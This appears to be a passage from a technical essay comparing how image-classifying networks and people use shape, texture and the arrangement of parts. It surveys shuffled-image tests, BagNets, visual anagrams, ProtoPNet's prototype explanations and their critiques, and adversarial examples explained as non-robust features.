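| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

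ResNet-50, ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are convolutional. CLIP is a system trained to match pictures with their captions.

The result for 36 pieces is the best evidence against the texture account. Shuffling moves the fur around but leaves it in the picture, so a network that mainly recognised fur should have stayed accurate. But the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with basic training fell from 95% to about 26%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that this may have been mistaken for reliance on texture in the original experiment.

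The comparison between columns is less reliable because the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remained after each alteration, with 1 representing the original picture. The smoothing filter, at almost the same setting, left texture at 0.52, while shuffling 36 pieces left shape at 0.18. The 80% accuracy was therefore achieved with about half the texture remaining, and the 28% with most of the shape gone. In supplementary tests that weakened two cues at once, networks did best when only shape was left intact, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. These results support Burgert and colleagues' ranking of the cues, at least for everyday photographs.

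Besides disrupting local shape, shuffling 36 pieces scrambles the global arrangement at least as thoroughly as shuffling nine, breaks up any texture whose pattern is wider than 37 pixels, and adds a grid of false edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge the false edges and note that newer training methods may have prepared some networks for such damage, because these methods often include pictures with blocks missing.

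People kept 97% of their accuracy when images were split into nine shuffled pieces, so they didn't need the right arrangement to choose among 16 categories either. The test shows only that both people and networks can often classify images without the right arrangement. It can't show that networks lack a human ability to use arrangement, because shuffling hardly lowered people's accuracy.

### Is the bias part of the design?

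In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) still defends the texture account, arguing that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information only moves upwards through the layers, are biased towards texture. Kayyam attributes the bias to their architecture and expects it to persist even with more data or more varied training pictures. On this view, removing it would require new architectures that combine information from across the whole image and represent how parts relate to one another.

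The two ResNet-50s in Burgert and colleagues' table have the same architecture and number of weights, but with images cut into 36 shuffled pieces, the one with newer training kept 62% of its accuracy and the other kept 28%, so neither architecture nor size can explain the difference. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on medical and satellite images. The medical networks depended more on colour, and the satellite networks lost much more accuracy when texture was smoothed. Convolutional networks can evidently learn to rely on quite different cues, depending on what distinguishes the labels in their training images.

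Training can also change the result of the original test. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* reports a shape bias of 0.90, within the human range, for a network whose training was modelled on the development of human vision. A control network had a shape bias of 0.34.

However, better training did not help every convolutional design equally. EfficientNet, MobileNetV3 and ConvMixer kept only 22% to 44% of their accuracy when images were cut into 36 pieces and shuffled, and Burgert and colleagues say that architecture may still play a role. Kayyam's claim about combining information from the whole image is also hard to judge from these results, because a network could have a high shape bias by recognising many short stretches of outline without checking how they fit together. Testing that requires pictures in which the pieces stay the same and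 only their arrangement changes.

### Classifying by patches alone

In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built networks that cannot use the arrangement of distant parts at all. They called them BagNets, because each treats a picture as a bag of small patches. The units of a BagNet have receptive fields of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. The network scores every patch separately for every label and averages the results:

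$$S_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_c(p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is a patch, $s_c(p_i)$ is its score for label $c$, and $S_c$ is the final score. A sum is the same in any order, so rearranging the patches would not change $S_c$. A patch with a dog's nose adds the same amount to the "dog" score whether it is below the eyes or in a corner. BagNets are a working version of the toy classifier that counts parts, except that what counts as a part is learned in training.

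Doshi and colleagues report that networks limited to small patches of a picture reached 41.4% accuracy on ImageNet with 9-pixel patches, 55.1% with 17-pixel patches and 61.3% with 33-pixel patches, where guessing would give 0.1%. A vision transformer that can use the whole picture reached 76.4%. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the area. A network can therefore reach most of the transformer's accuracy without relating one side of an object to the other.

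Accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot distinguish a classifier that tallies parts from one that judges the whole. Real dogs have their eyes, ears and snouts in the usual places, so a photograph that shows enough parts for a tally nearly always shows them in the right arrangement too.

The 15-point gap between the best BagNet and the transformer doesn't show whether the transformer uses the arrangement of parts, either. It might instead be adding up evidence from larger pieces. BagNets improve as their patches grow, and larger patches include some arrangement. A patch 33 pixels wide may contain both an eye and the bridge of a nose. There is no sharp boundary between a large part and a small whole, so an experiment has to specify the size of the pieces it keeps intact.

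### Silhouettes in the wrong arrangement

A silhouette has no fur or colour, only an outline. In 2018, Nicholas Baker and three colleagues compared people with convolutional networks on displays that kept an object's local outline but disrupted its global shape, and on displays that did the opposite. When the global shape was disrupted, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as for the intact shapes. When only the local outline changed, people had no difficulty, but the networks no longer classified the objects correctly. The researchers concluded that networks can use the relations between nearby edges but have no access to global shape.

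The silhouettes had no surface texture, so these results better fit the idea that networks rely on local shape than the idea that they rely on texture. People also did far worse with these silhouettes than with Burgert and colleagues' shuffled photographs, where they kept 76% of their accuracy even when the images were cut into 36 pieces. The photographs still contained fur, colour and recognisable details, which people can evidently use when the arrangement is wrong, so arrangement matters most to people when they have few other cues.

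Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, rearranged animal silhouettes. According to Doshi and colleagues, Baker and Elder cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half, and rejoined the two. Each half keeps its own outline, but the legs point the wrong way for the body. Baker and Elder conclude that networks lack people's sensitivity to how local pieces of shape fit together.

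Doshi and colleagues have two reservations about this test. The flip barely changes a symmetrical shape, such as a turtle seen from above, and a plain black shape can hide small differences in arrangement that would be obvious in a photograph. The test could also overstate a network's sensitivity to arrangement, because the cut may create a jagged step at the join, and the network might respond to the step without detecting that the halves don't match.

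People also perceive shape from more than an outline. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that shading, shadows and internal contours convey shape, especially from unusual viewpoints. A network that fails to recognize silhouettes might therefore still use an object's three-dimensional form in a photograph. The paper's experiments use 120,000 computer-generated images with substituted textures, so that researchers can add these cues separately.

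Not every stage of human vision is sensitive to the arrangement of parts. Jagadeesh and Gardner, in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, studied brain regions that respond selectively to categories of object and that many researchers think underlie object perception. Activity in these regions distinguished one category from another, but not natural images from scrambled ones with the same visual features. Networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive. People easily notice the scrambling, so some other part of their visual system must supply the information. In this respect, the networks resemble one stage of human vision but do not match what a person finally reports.

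Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a network's deeper layers contained information about shape, but the network did not use it consistently to choose a label. The silhouette experiments measure only the label, so they show that global shape made little difference to the networks' answers, but they don't establish that networks have "no access" to it.

### Two animals from sixteen patches

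Doshi and colleagues used visual anagrams to create pictures that could be recognised only from the arrangement of their pieces. Each anagram is a set of 16 square patches that looks like one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant.

They made the anagrams with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a written description. The procedure for a wolf and an elephant is roughly this:

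1. Estimate what noise to remove to make the current picture look more like a wolf.
2. Rearrange the patches of the same picture, and estimate what noise to remove to make that version look more like an elephant.
3. Move the pieces of the second estimate back to their original positions and add the two estimates.
4. Remove the combined noise and repeat.

The combined estimate is

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{wolf}} + \Pi^{-1}(\epsilon_{\text{elephant}})$$

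where $\Pi^{-1}$ undoes the rearrangement. At the end, the program cuts the finished picture into a 4-by-4 grid and produces both orders. The two pictures contain exactly the same patches, so a tally of what is inside the patches must come out the same for both.

The set has 72 pairs of pictures showing nine kinds of animal. A network's configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which it labels both animals correctly. Random guessing would score (1/9)² = 1/81, or about 1.2%. A strict tally of parts scores 0%, because it must give both pictures in a pair the same label and so can never get both right.

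| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs correct, of 72 | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | pictures with text | 75.0% | 56 | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | pictures without labels | 84.1% | 44 | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | labelled pictures | 76.4% | 17 | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | labelled pictures | – | 12 | 16.7% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | labelled pictures | 61.3% | 4 | 5.5% |
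| BagNet, 17 pixels | labelled pictures | 55.1% | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | labelled pictures | 41.4% | 2 | 2.8% |

The SigLIP transformer and the ordinary ViT-B/16 are the same type and size and have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP gets more than three times as many pairs right. We couldn't have predicted this gap from their accuracy on ordinary photographs. Nor do the results divide simply between convolutional networks and transformers, since ViT-B/16 scores much closer to ResNet-50 than to SigLIP.

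ResNet-50's score is low, but higher than a strict tally of the patches would produce. It got twelve pairs right, far more than the one expected from guessing. Some of these might come from the joins between patches, where changing the order creates new edges and corners. A BagNet can also use the joins, because its receptive fields extend across them, and the best one got four pairs right. This suggests that the joins don't explain all of ResNet-50's successes, though ResNet-50 may also be better at using them. ResNet-50 probably uses some larger-scale arrangement, but not reliably.

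The score may also be low for reasons unrelated to arrangement. The pictures look like paintings in black on a grey background, and a network trained on labelled photographs might misclassify such paintings even if they weren't anagrams. SigLIP's training on pictures with text from many sources may have prepared it better for this style. A pair also counts only if both pictures are classified correctly, so a network that recognised each picture 50% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 25%.

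Doshi and colleagues therefore also looked inside the networks. They measured how similar the activations were for 60 pairs of pictures made of the same patches but showing different animals, and for 60 pairs made of different patches but showing the same animal. In EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained on pictures with text, the activations in the early layers were more similar for pairs with the same patches. This began to change somewhat past the middle, and by the last layers only the animal mattered. In ResNet-50, shared patches made more difference than a shared animal in every layer, including the last. Unfamiliar paint is a much less plausible explanation for this result than for a wrong label.

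They also restricted self-attention in DINOv2, the mechanism through which its image patches exchange information. In one layer at a time, they let each patch exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, or only with patches further away. The class token, an extra list of numbers from which the network predicts the label, could still draw on every patch. When patches could use only nearby patches, the configural shape score dropped sharply if the restricted layer was near the middle of the network. The score hardly changed when they could use only distant ones. The ordinary ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches. The middle layers of DINOv2 therefore appear to use patches elsewhere in the picture to revise what each patch represents, which no BagNet can do.

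This supports the part of Kayyam's argument about combining information from the whole image. The networks at the top of the ranking are all transformers, which can relate distant patches in any layer. But the architecture alone is not enough, because the ordinary ViT-B/16 is also a transformer.

The anagrams also show that a high shape bias does not guarantee sensitivity to how parts are arranged. Three training methods that make networks choose shape more often in cue-conflict pictures had little or no effect on the configural shape score. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and the configural shape score was 0.64. One of the methods trains the network on pictures whose textures are unrelated to the object. Doshi and colleagues examined which parts of a picture most influenced such a network and found that it still responded to small, heavily textured fragments.

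A high score on anagrams is good evidence that a network uses global arrangement, but weaker evidence that it puts together eyes, ears and snouts. The 16 patches are arbitrary squares and may cut an ear in two. Doshi and colleagues say their test does not directly measure how networks compose objects from parts. A network could score well by recognising the overall outline without detecting any part that people have a name for.

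### A cat filled with crosses

A September 2026 study in the journal *iScience* tested silhouettes again, on many more networks. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University's medical school compared people with more than 200 networks that differed widely in design and training. According to the news agency dpa-AFX's report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a surface pattern, such as fur, with no outline. A third kind was filled with many small objects, which preserved the objects' internal details but destroyed the usual outline.

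None of the networks fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. They did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Comparing these patterns is a stricter test than comparing average accuracy, because a network could match people's average by doing better with fur and worse with outlines.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still easily name the animal or object. Most networks failed completely and, according to Deutschlandfunk (2026), labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail. This is another cue conflict, but it avoids a weakness of the 2018 pictures because small crosses don't bring in pieces of another animal's outline.

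The answers are more reasonable than they sound, because "crossword puzzle", "window screen" and "chain mail" are all among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and a region full of small crosses does look like them. A network trained to name whatever is in the picture has never learned that the outline matters more than the pattern inside it, and people may better understand what the experimenter is asking. But the networks also did worse than people on the solid black silhouettes, which contain no competing pattern, so the choice of which cue to name doesn't explain the whole gap.

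### Which networks come closest to people

The networks that behave most like people in these experiments are mostly transformers trained on pictures and text. CLIP came closest of the 12 networks that Burgert and colleagues tested, and with 36 shuffled pieces it matched people to within a percentage point. On the anagrams, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP approached the human score, as did the larger DINOv2 networks, which learn from pictures without text or labels. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* found that vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on pictures with captions, matched or exceeded people's accuracy. CoCa's ranking of the conditions by difficulty was also the most common ranking among individual participants.

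Kato, He and colleagues likewise found that networks trained on pictures with text had success rates closer to people's than ordinary image classifiers did. But this advantage disappeared when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or tested it on its own. The anagrams test a different ability, which may explain why the same kind of training went with near-human scores there. An anagram still has painted detail inside the animal, and the network can use how this detail is distributed over the picture, whereas a silhouette has only an outline. Networks such as SigLIP may be good at relating distant details but poor at recognising an object that has none.

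Burgert and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which networks that coped well with distorted pictures still made different mistakes from people. This is a further reason to be careful with the word "closest". CLIP and people both averaged 76%, but they could have succeeded on different photographs.

Most of the best performers are not strictly image classifiers. SigLIP and CLIP learned from text, and DINOv2 learned from unlabelled pictures before receiving a final layer that assigns ImageNet's labels. Researchers found most of the dog-head, wheel and snow detectors in networks that learned from labels alone, such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and InceptionV1. ResNet-50 and the ordinary ViT-B/16 also learned from labels alone, and they got fewer than a quarter of the anagram pairs right. Training a network only to name what is in a photograph seems to do little to make it sensitive to whether the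 parts are in the right places.

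## A classifier built to decide by comparing parts

In the cases so far, researchers tried to work out how a trained network reached its answers. Another approach is to design part of the decision procedure before training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) did this in *This Looks Like That* with ProtoPNet, a network that identifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with patches from its training pictures. They modelled it on a birdwatcher who explains that a bird's head and wing bars look like those of a clay-coloured sparrow.

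### From patches to a species

ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of an ordinary network, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34. The rest of the procedure is new.

1. The convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid. Each of the 49 positions has a list of between 128 and 512 activations.
2. The network compares these lists with 2,000 stored lists, called prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. Each prototype is a copy of the list at one position in one training photograph, so people can look up the patch it came from.
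3. For each prototype, the network finds the closest of the 49 lists and converts the distance into a similarity score.
4. For each species, it multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the answer.

The similarity score for prototype $p_j$ is

$$g_j = \max_{z}\; \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $z$ runs over the 49 lists, $\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between $z$ and $p_j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the score finite when the match is exact.

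The following example uses invented numbers. There are two species with two prototypes each, and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. Each prototype has weight 1 for its own species and 0 for the other.

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker's head | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Woodpecker's wing | 0.2 | 1.79 |
| Sparrow's head | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Sparrow's wing | 1.5 | 0.51 |

The woodpecker's total is 4.83 and the sparrow's is 1.61, so the network classifies the bird as a woodpecker. Each prototype's best match can be anywhere in the photograph, and the network adds the scores without checking whether the head is in the right place relative to the wing. In this respect, ProtoPNet is closer to the toy classifier that counts parts than to the one that checks their arrangement.

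The training program is given only species labels, with no marks for heads or wings. Besides classification errors, it penalises the classifier when none of a picture's patches is close to a prototype of its own species, or when one of them is close to a prototype of another species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture of the same species. Finally, it adjusts the weights, pushing those that connect a prototype to other species towards zero. This discourages answers of the form "it is not a sparrow, so it must be a woodpecker".

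Building in this procedure had little effect on accuracy. On cropped photographs, ProtoPNet scored between 76% and 80%, depending on which of six networks supplied its convolutional layers, while the ordinary versions of those networks scored between 75% and 82%. ProtoPNet did better than the ordinary version with both VGG networks, and 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points worse with the other four. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets together raised accuracy to 84.8%.

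An ordinary classifier also usually ends with a weighted sum, but the activations it adds up have no names. ProtoPNet attaches a picture to each term of its sum, so how closely its reasoning resembles a birdwatcher's depends on whether each picture shows what its term measures.

### A head that matches a stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that such explanations make sense only if ProtoPNet scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested whether patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people, and whether the reverse holds.

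For the first test, the researchers chose photographs in which the network had matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a stored head to the bird's head. They then changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to notice, so that the prototype's best match moved elsewhere. In one case, the stored head matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before. The network still named the right species. In the worked example, the woodpecker's total would still be 4.83 if the patch at distance 0.05 showed a stomach.

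The researchers tried this on 200 photographs, using the five most similar prototypes in each. They could move at least one of the five in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 layers and in 93.0% with ResNet-34 layers. Carefully designed noise can mislead image classifiers in general, but here it made the explanation absurd without changing the correct answer.

The second test used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint artefacts. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the pictures of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 alone, as might happen when pictures come from different sources. After training on this mixture, the network with ResNet-18 layers scored 80.2% on test pictures treated the same way, but only 44.8% on the uncompressed originals. The two test sets differ only in the pictures of the 100 compressed species. If the network was about equally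 accurate on both halves in the first test set, its accuracy on the compressed species must have fallen from about 80% to about 9% when the compression was removed.

Similarity scores also dropped sharply for patches that look the same to people with and without compression. The network had evidently learned to use the compression artefacts, yet its explanations showed only one piece of a bird next to another. The stored patches also contain the artefacts, but a viewer would hardly notice them.

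Both problems have partial remedies. Training on pictures with designed noise reduced the first test's success rate to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. Compressing random training pictures of every species worked better. Accuracy on compressed and uncompressed pictures then differed by less than two percentage points, and the similarity scores changed less erratically.

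*Birds look like cars* (2025) gives an even more extreme example of a classifier whose similarity scores don't reflect resemblances a person would see. It describes a manipulated version of ProtoViT, a transformer descendant of ProtoPNet, that identifies bird species with 85% accuracy using patches of cars as its prototypes. This works because the earlier layers can learn to give a bird patch and a car patch similar lists of activations. Like the networks built to produce misleading visualizations, it shows what can happen, not what ordinary training does.

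We know exactly how ProtoPNet combines its parts, and the rule is simple enough to check by hand. But what each part means depends on the layers below, which are as hard to interpret as those of any other classifier, so knowing the last step doesn't establish that the whole procedure is human-like. *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), points out that even a correct match between two heads could be due to colour, outline or texture, which the similarity score doesn't distinguish.

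### Which pixels produce the match

ProtoPNet also draws a box around the region that matched. It enlarges the 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and marks the highest values. This assumes that each of the 49 lists describes only its own square. In a deep network, a list can depend on a much larger area, called its receptive field. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, argue that the prototypes in ProtoPNet and its derivatives match the entire image, not just the boxed region.

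Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much a prototype's similarity score depends on pixels outside its box. They took the prototype with the highest similarity in each test photograph and altered only the pixels outside its box, to lower its score as much as possible. If the score depended only on what was inside the box, it would stay the same. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-34 layers, it fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. With VGG-16 layers, which have smaller receptive fields, the score fell by only 7.0%.

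These are close to worst cases, because the program searched for the most damaging changes. Most of each score still remained, so the box is a rough guide to the source of the match.

Sacha and colleagues also found a fairly easy fix. During training they ran each picture through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the matched region hidden, and penalised differences between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in half of the training pictures. The drop in the score shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs. This ties the score to the region in the box, but the network could still be responding to something in that region that people wouldn't notice.

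According to *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), an imprecise box can also make a network look worse than it is by falsely suggesting that it relies on the background. More faithful ways of tracing the score back to pixels reduce this impression.

### What people make of the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use ProtoPNet's explanations to judge its answers. Each study had 50 participants, recruited online, who saw the matched pairs of patches but no species names. The researchers left out most of the technical detail, so the studies tested the matches more than the weighted sum.

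In one study, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and said whether they thought the answer was correct. They believed 73.2% of the correct answers and 53.6% of the wrong ones. In another, they saw explanations for four different species and picked the correct one 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Participants did better on this task, at 71.2%, with GradCAM, which adds a heat map to an ordinary network after training, though the GradCAM study presented its explanations differently. Building the explanation into the classifier did not make the explanation more useful for this task.

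Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship between these ratings and ProtoPNet's scores. The correlations were −0.25 ($p$ = 0.49) and −0.52 ($p$ = 0.12), both in the expected direction because a negative correlation here meant agreement. These values correspond to about ten data points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree, a related model that classifies images through a series of yes-or-no decisions about prototypes.

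In other studies, people judged the prototypes themselves. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people judged prototypes for everyday categories, and only 27% of ProtoPNet's were fully useful for identifying the category. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) had people compare 1,104 pairs of prototypes from different networks and choose the more interpretable one. They preferred those of TesNet, another descendant of ProtoPNet, 73% of the time. TesNet also did much better in the test by Sacha and colleagues, where its score fell by only 3.4%. In this case, the network that people preferred also had the more trustworthy boxes, though preferring one picture to another doesn't show that the viewer understands either of them.

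### The designers' reply

Chen and colleagues mainly argue that ProtoPNet uses its explanations to compute its answer. The similarity scores are the terms it adds up to get that answer, whereas a heat map or a computed picture is a reconstruction made afterward. None of the experiments contradicts this. The criticism concerns the pictures attached to the scores.

Chen and colleagues also checked what the prototypes respond to by searching the whole collection for the patches closest to each one. For one prototype, these were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, they were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. They report that a prototype's closest patches generally show the same thing. The exceptions are mostly background patches, which a program can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues agree that ProtoPNets usually give understandable explanations, and present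 their own results as a call for caution.

*This Looks Like Those* (2023), by some of the same designers, addresses the problem of ambiguous patches. Its method, ProtoConcepts, shows several training patches for each prototype so that viewers can see what the patches have in common. In a user study, people scored 62.1% with these explanations and 51.5% with ProtoPNet's, and the lower score was not significantly better than guessing. More examples evidently help, but viewers still have to work out the common feature themselves, as they do with the photographs that activate a unit most strongly.

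The original claim was also modest in one respect, since Chen and colleagues wanted a form of explanation that "agrees with the way humans describe their own thinking", and a list of matching parts has that form. Their claim that the network reasons in a way "qualitatively similar" to an ornithologist was stronger, because an ornithologist and a listener would usually agree on what makes two heads alike.

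### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Newer networks do not fix these problems by themselves. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) put the original ProtoPNet on top of DINOv2, and in the two examples it shows, the prototypes matched mostly background. The paper's own method found separate prototypes for the head, wing, tail and legs. *ProtoMask* (2025) deals with location more directly by first cutting the picture into segments, so a prototype can respond only to what is inside a segment.

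A prototype can also respond to different things in different pictures. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split such a prototype in two. In a test with computer-drawn birds, the method split one prototype into one for a red wing with a leg and one for a leg alone. The prototypes in *Tell me why* (2025), built on large pretrained vision models, were more consistent from the start. In a user study with 50 pictures per prototype, on average 86% of a prototype's pictures fitted a single category, such as a bird's breast.

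ProtoPNet's explanations often show only the prototypes with the highest similarity. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) argues that these may not be enough to justify the answer. If a viewer of the worked example knows only that the woodpecker's head has the highest similarity, 3.04, the two sparrow prototypes could have up to 3.04 each, for a total of 6.08, and the sparrow might win. The paper proposes explanations that include enough information to guarantee the answer. These fully account for the sum, but they don't explain what the similarities mean.

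Progress on similarity itself is harder to judge. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports that its prototypes look 17% more like the input, on average, than those of the best earlier method. It measured this with two programs designed to approximate human judgments, because asking people was not feasible. Elhadri and colleagues consider the gap between human and computed similarity unresolved.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) changes more of the design. Its network assigns every position in a picture to exactly one of 1,024 learned concepts, with at most 16 concepts per picture. A second code records how the concept looks in that picture, such as the type of wheel. A classifier that uses only these codes and their positions reaches 83.2% on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for the unmodified DINOv2. The concepts were also more consistent across pictures than those of a rival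 method that relies on language. But a small transformer combines the concepts before the final layer assigns a label, so a person can no longer check the whole rule by adding up similarities.

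## Features that networks use and people do not

The faint noise that made ProtoPNet match a stored head to a bird's stomach was an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make a network go wrong. The alteration is usually too slight for people to notice. In the best-known case, an altered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda, but a network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) also describes visible alterations, such as stickers that make a network classify a stop sign as a yield sign.

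The panda's eyes and ears are still in the altered photograph. If the network relied only on features like these, as people do, the change should not have affected its classification.

Researchers compute adversarial examples much as they compute feature visualizations, by adjusting pixels. They start from a photograph instead of noise, and limit how far the picture may change:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\lVert x'-x\rVert\,\le\,\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', t)$$

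Here $x$ is the photograph, $t$ is the intended wrong label, $L$ is the network's error when $t$ is treated as the correct label, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed.

A tiny change to each pixel can have a large effect when many pixels change at once. Suppose a classifier adds two features and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The first feature is ear shape, which gives +1 for a cat's ears and −1 for a dog's. The second is the summed brightness of 1,000 scattered pixels, on a scale where black is −0.5, mid-grey is 0 and white is 0.5. Each of these pixels averages 0.002 in photos of cats and −0.002 in photos of dogs, so a typical cat photo scores 1 + 2 = 3. Darkening each of these pixels by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, lowers the second feature from 2 to −2. The total is then −1, so the classifier answers "dog", although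 the ears haven't changed.

An alteration computed to make one network mislabel a picture often makes networks with different designs and training pictures mislabel it too, sometimes with the same wrong label. Researchers first suspected that networks had memorised accidental details of their training pictures, but details peculiar to one training set wouldn't explain why the alteration also works on networks trained on other pictures.

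### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations change something that really does help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

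$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\,\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

In the cat example, ear shape is a robust feature, while the scattered pixels are useful but non-robust because the worst allowed change to the image reverses their correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor ear shape over the pixels.

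Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain features that networks use and people do not. They made a training set in which only those features reliably predicted the label.

1. Train an ordinary network on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.
2. Give each training picture a new target label, either at random or by a fixed rule, for example one that turns every cat into a dog.
3. Alter the picture slightly, until the trained network assigns it the target label.
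4. Store the altered picture under the target label. A person sees a cat labelled "dog".
5. Train a new network on these pictures only, and test it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
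|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. A person who learned the ten categories from these pictures would do no better than that with the random labels, and worse with the fixed rule. If every visible cat is labeled "dog", a learner who relies on ears and whiskers will call all ordinary cats dogs and score close to zero. The network trained with the fixed rule still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something that the alterations added to the "dog" pictures and that real photographs of dogs also contain.

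The fixed rule probably gives lower accuracy than random labels because the network also learns to associate the visible features with the wrong labels. On an ordinary photograph of a dog, those features then make the network less likely to choose the right answer.

In a reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues filtered a training set using a network that had learned to withstand adversarial examples by training on them with their true labels. For each picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. The new picture should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A second network, trained on these pictures in the ordinary way, classified ordinary test pictures well and withstood many adversarial alterations. When they used an ordinary network as the filter, the network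 trained on the resulting pictures was accurate but had almost no resistance to such alterations. The vulnerability therefore depends on which features the training pictures contain as well as on the training method.

This may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks learn the same non-robust features from similar photographs, a change to those features will mislead all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered pictures made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also misled most often by ordinary adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

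"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". Its experiment shows that a network can classify images fairly accurately using only features people can't see, and that changing those features can change its answer even when the visible ones stay the same. The experiment doesn't measure how much of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from each kind. A network that scores 95.3% might get most of its correct answers from either kind, or it might use both and still do well without one of them.

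Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that methods which make explanations readable by favouring natural-looking pictures hide features that the network uses. The penalties in feature visualization, for example, suppress fine patterns. Some of these patterns may be by-products of pooling, but a researcher who removes them all will find mostly features that people can see. The same unit can respond both to objects that people recognize and to patterns that they cannot see. When Bau and colleagues altered a picture of a ski resort invisibly, units that detect beds and sofas became active.

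### What the replies changed

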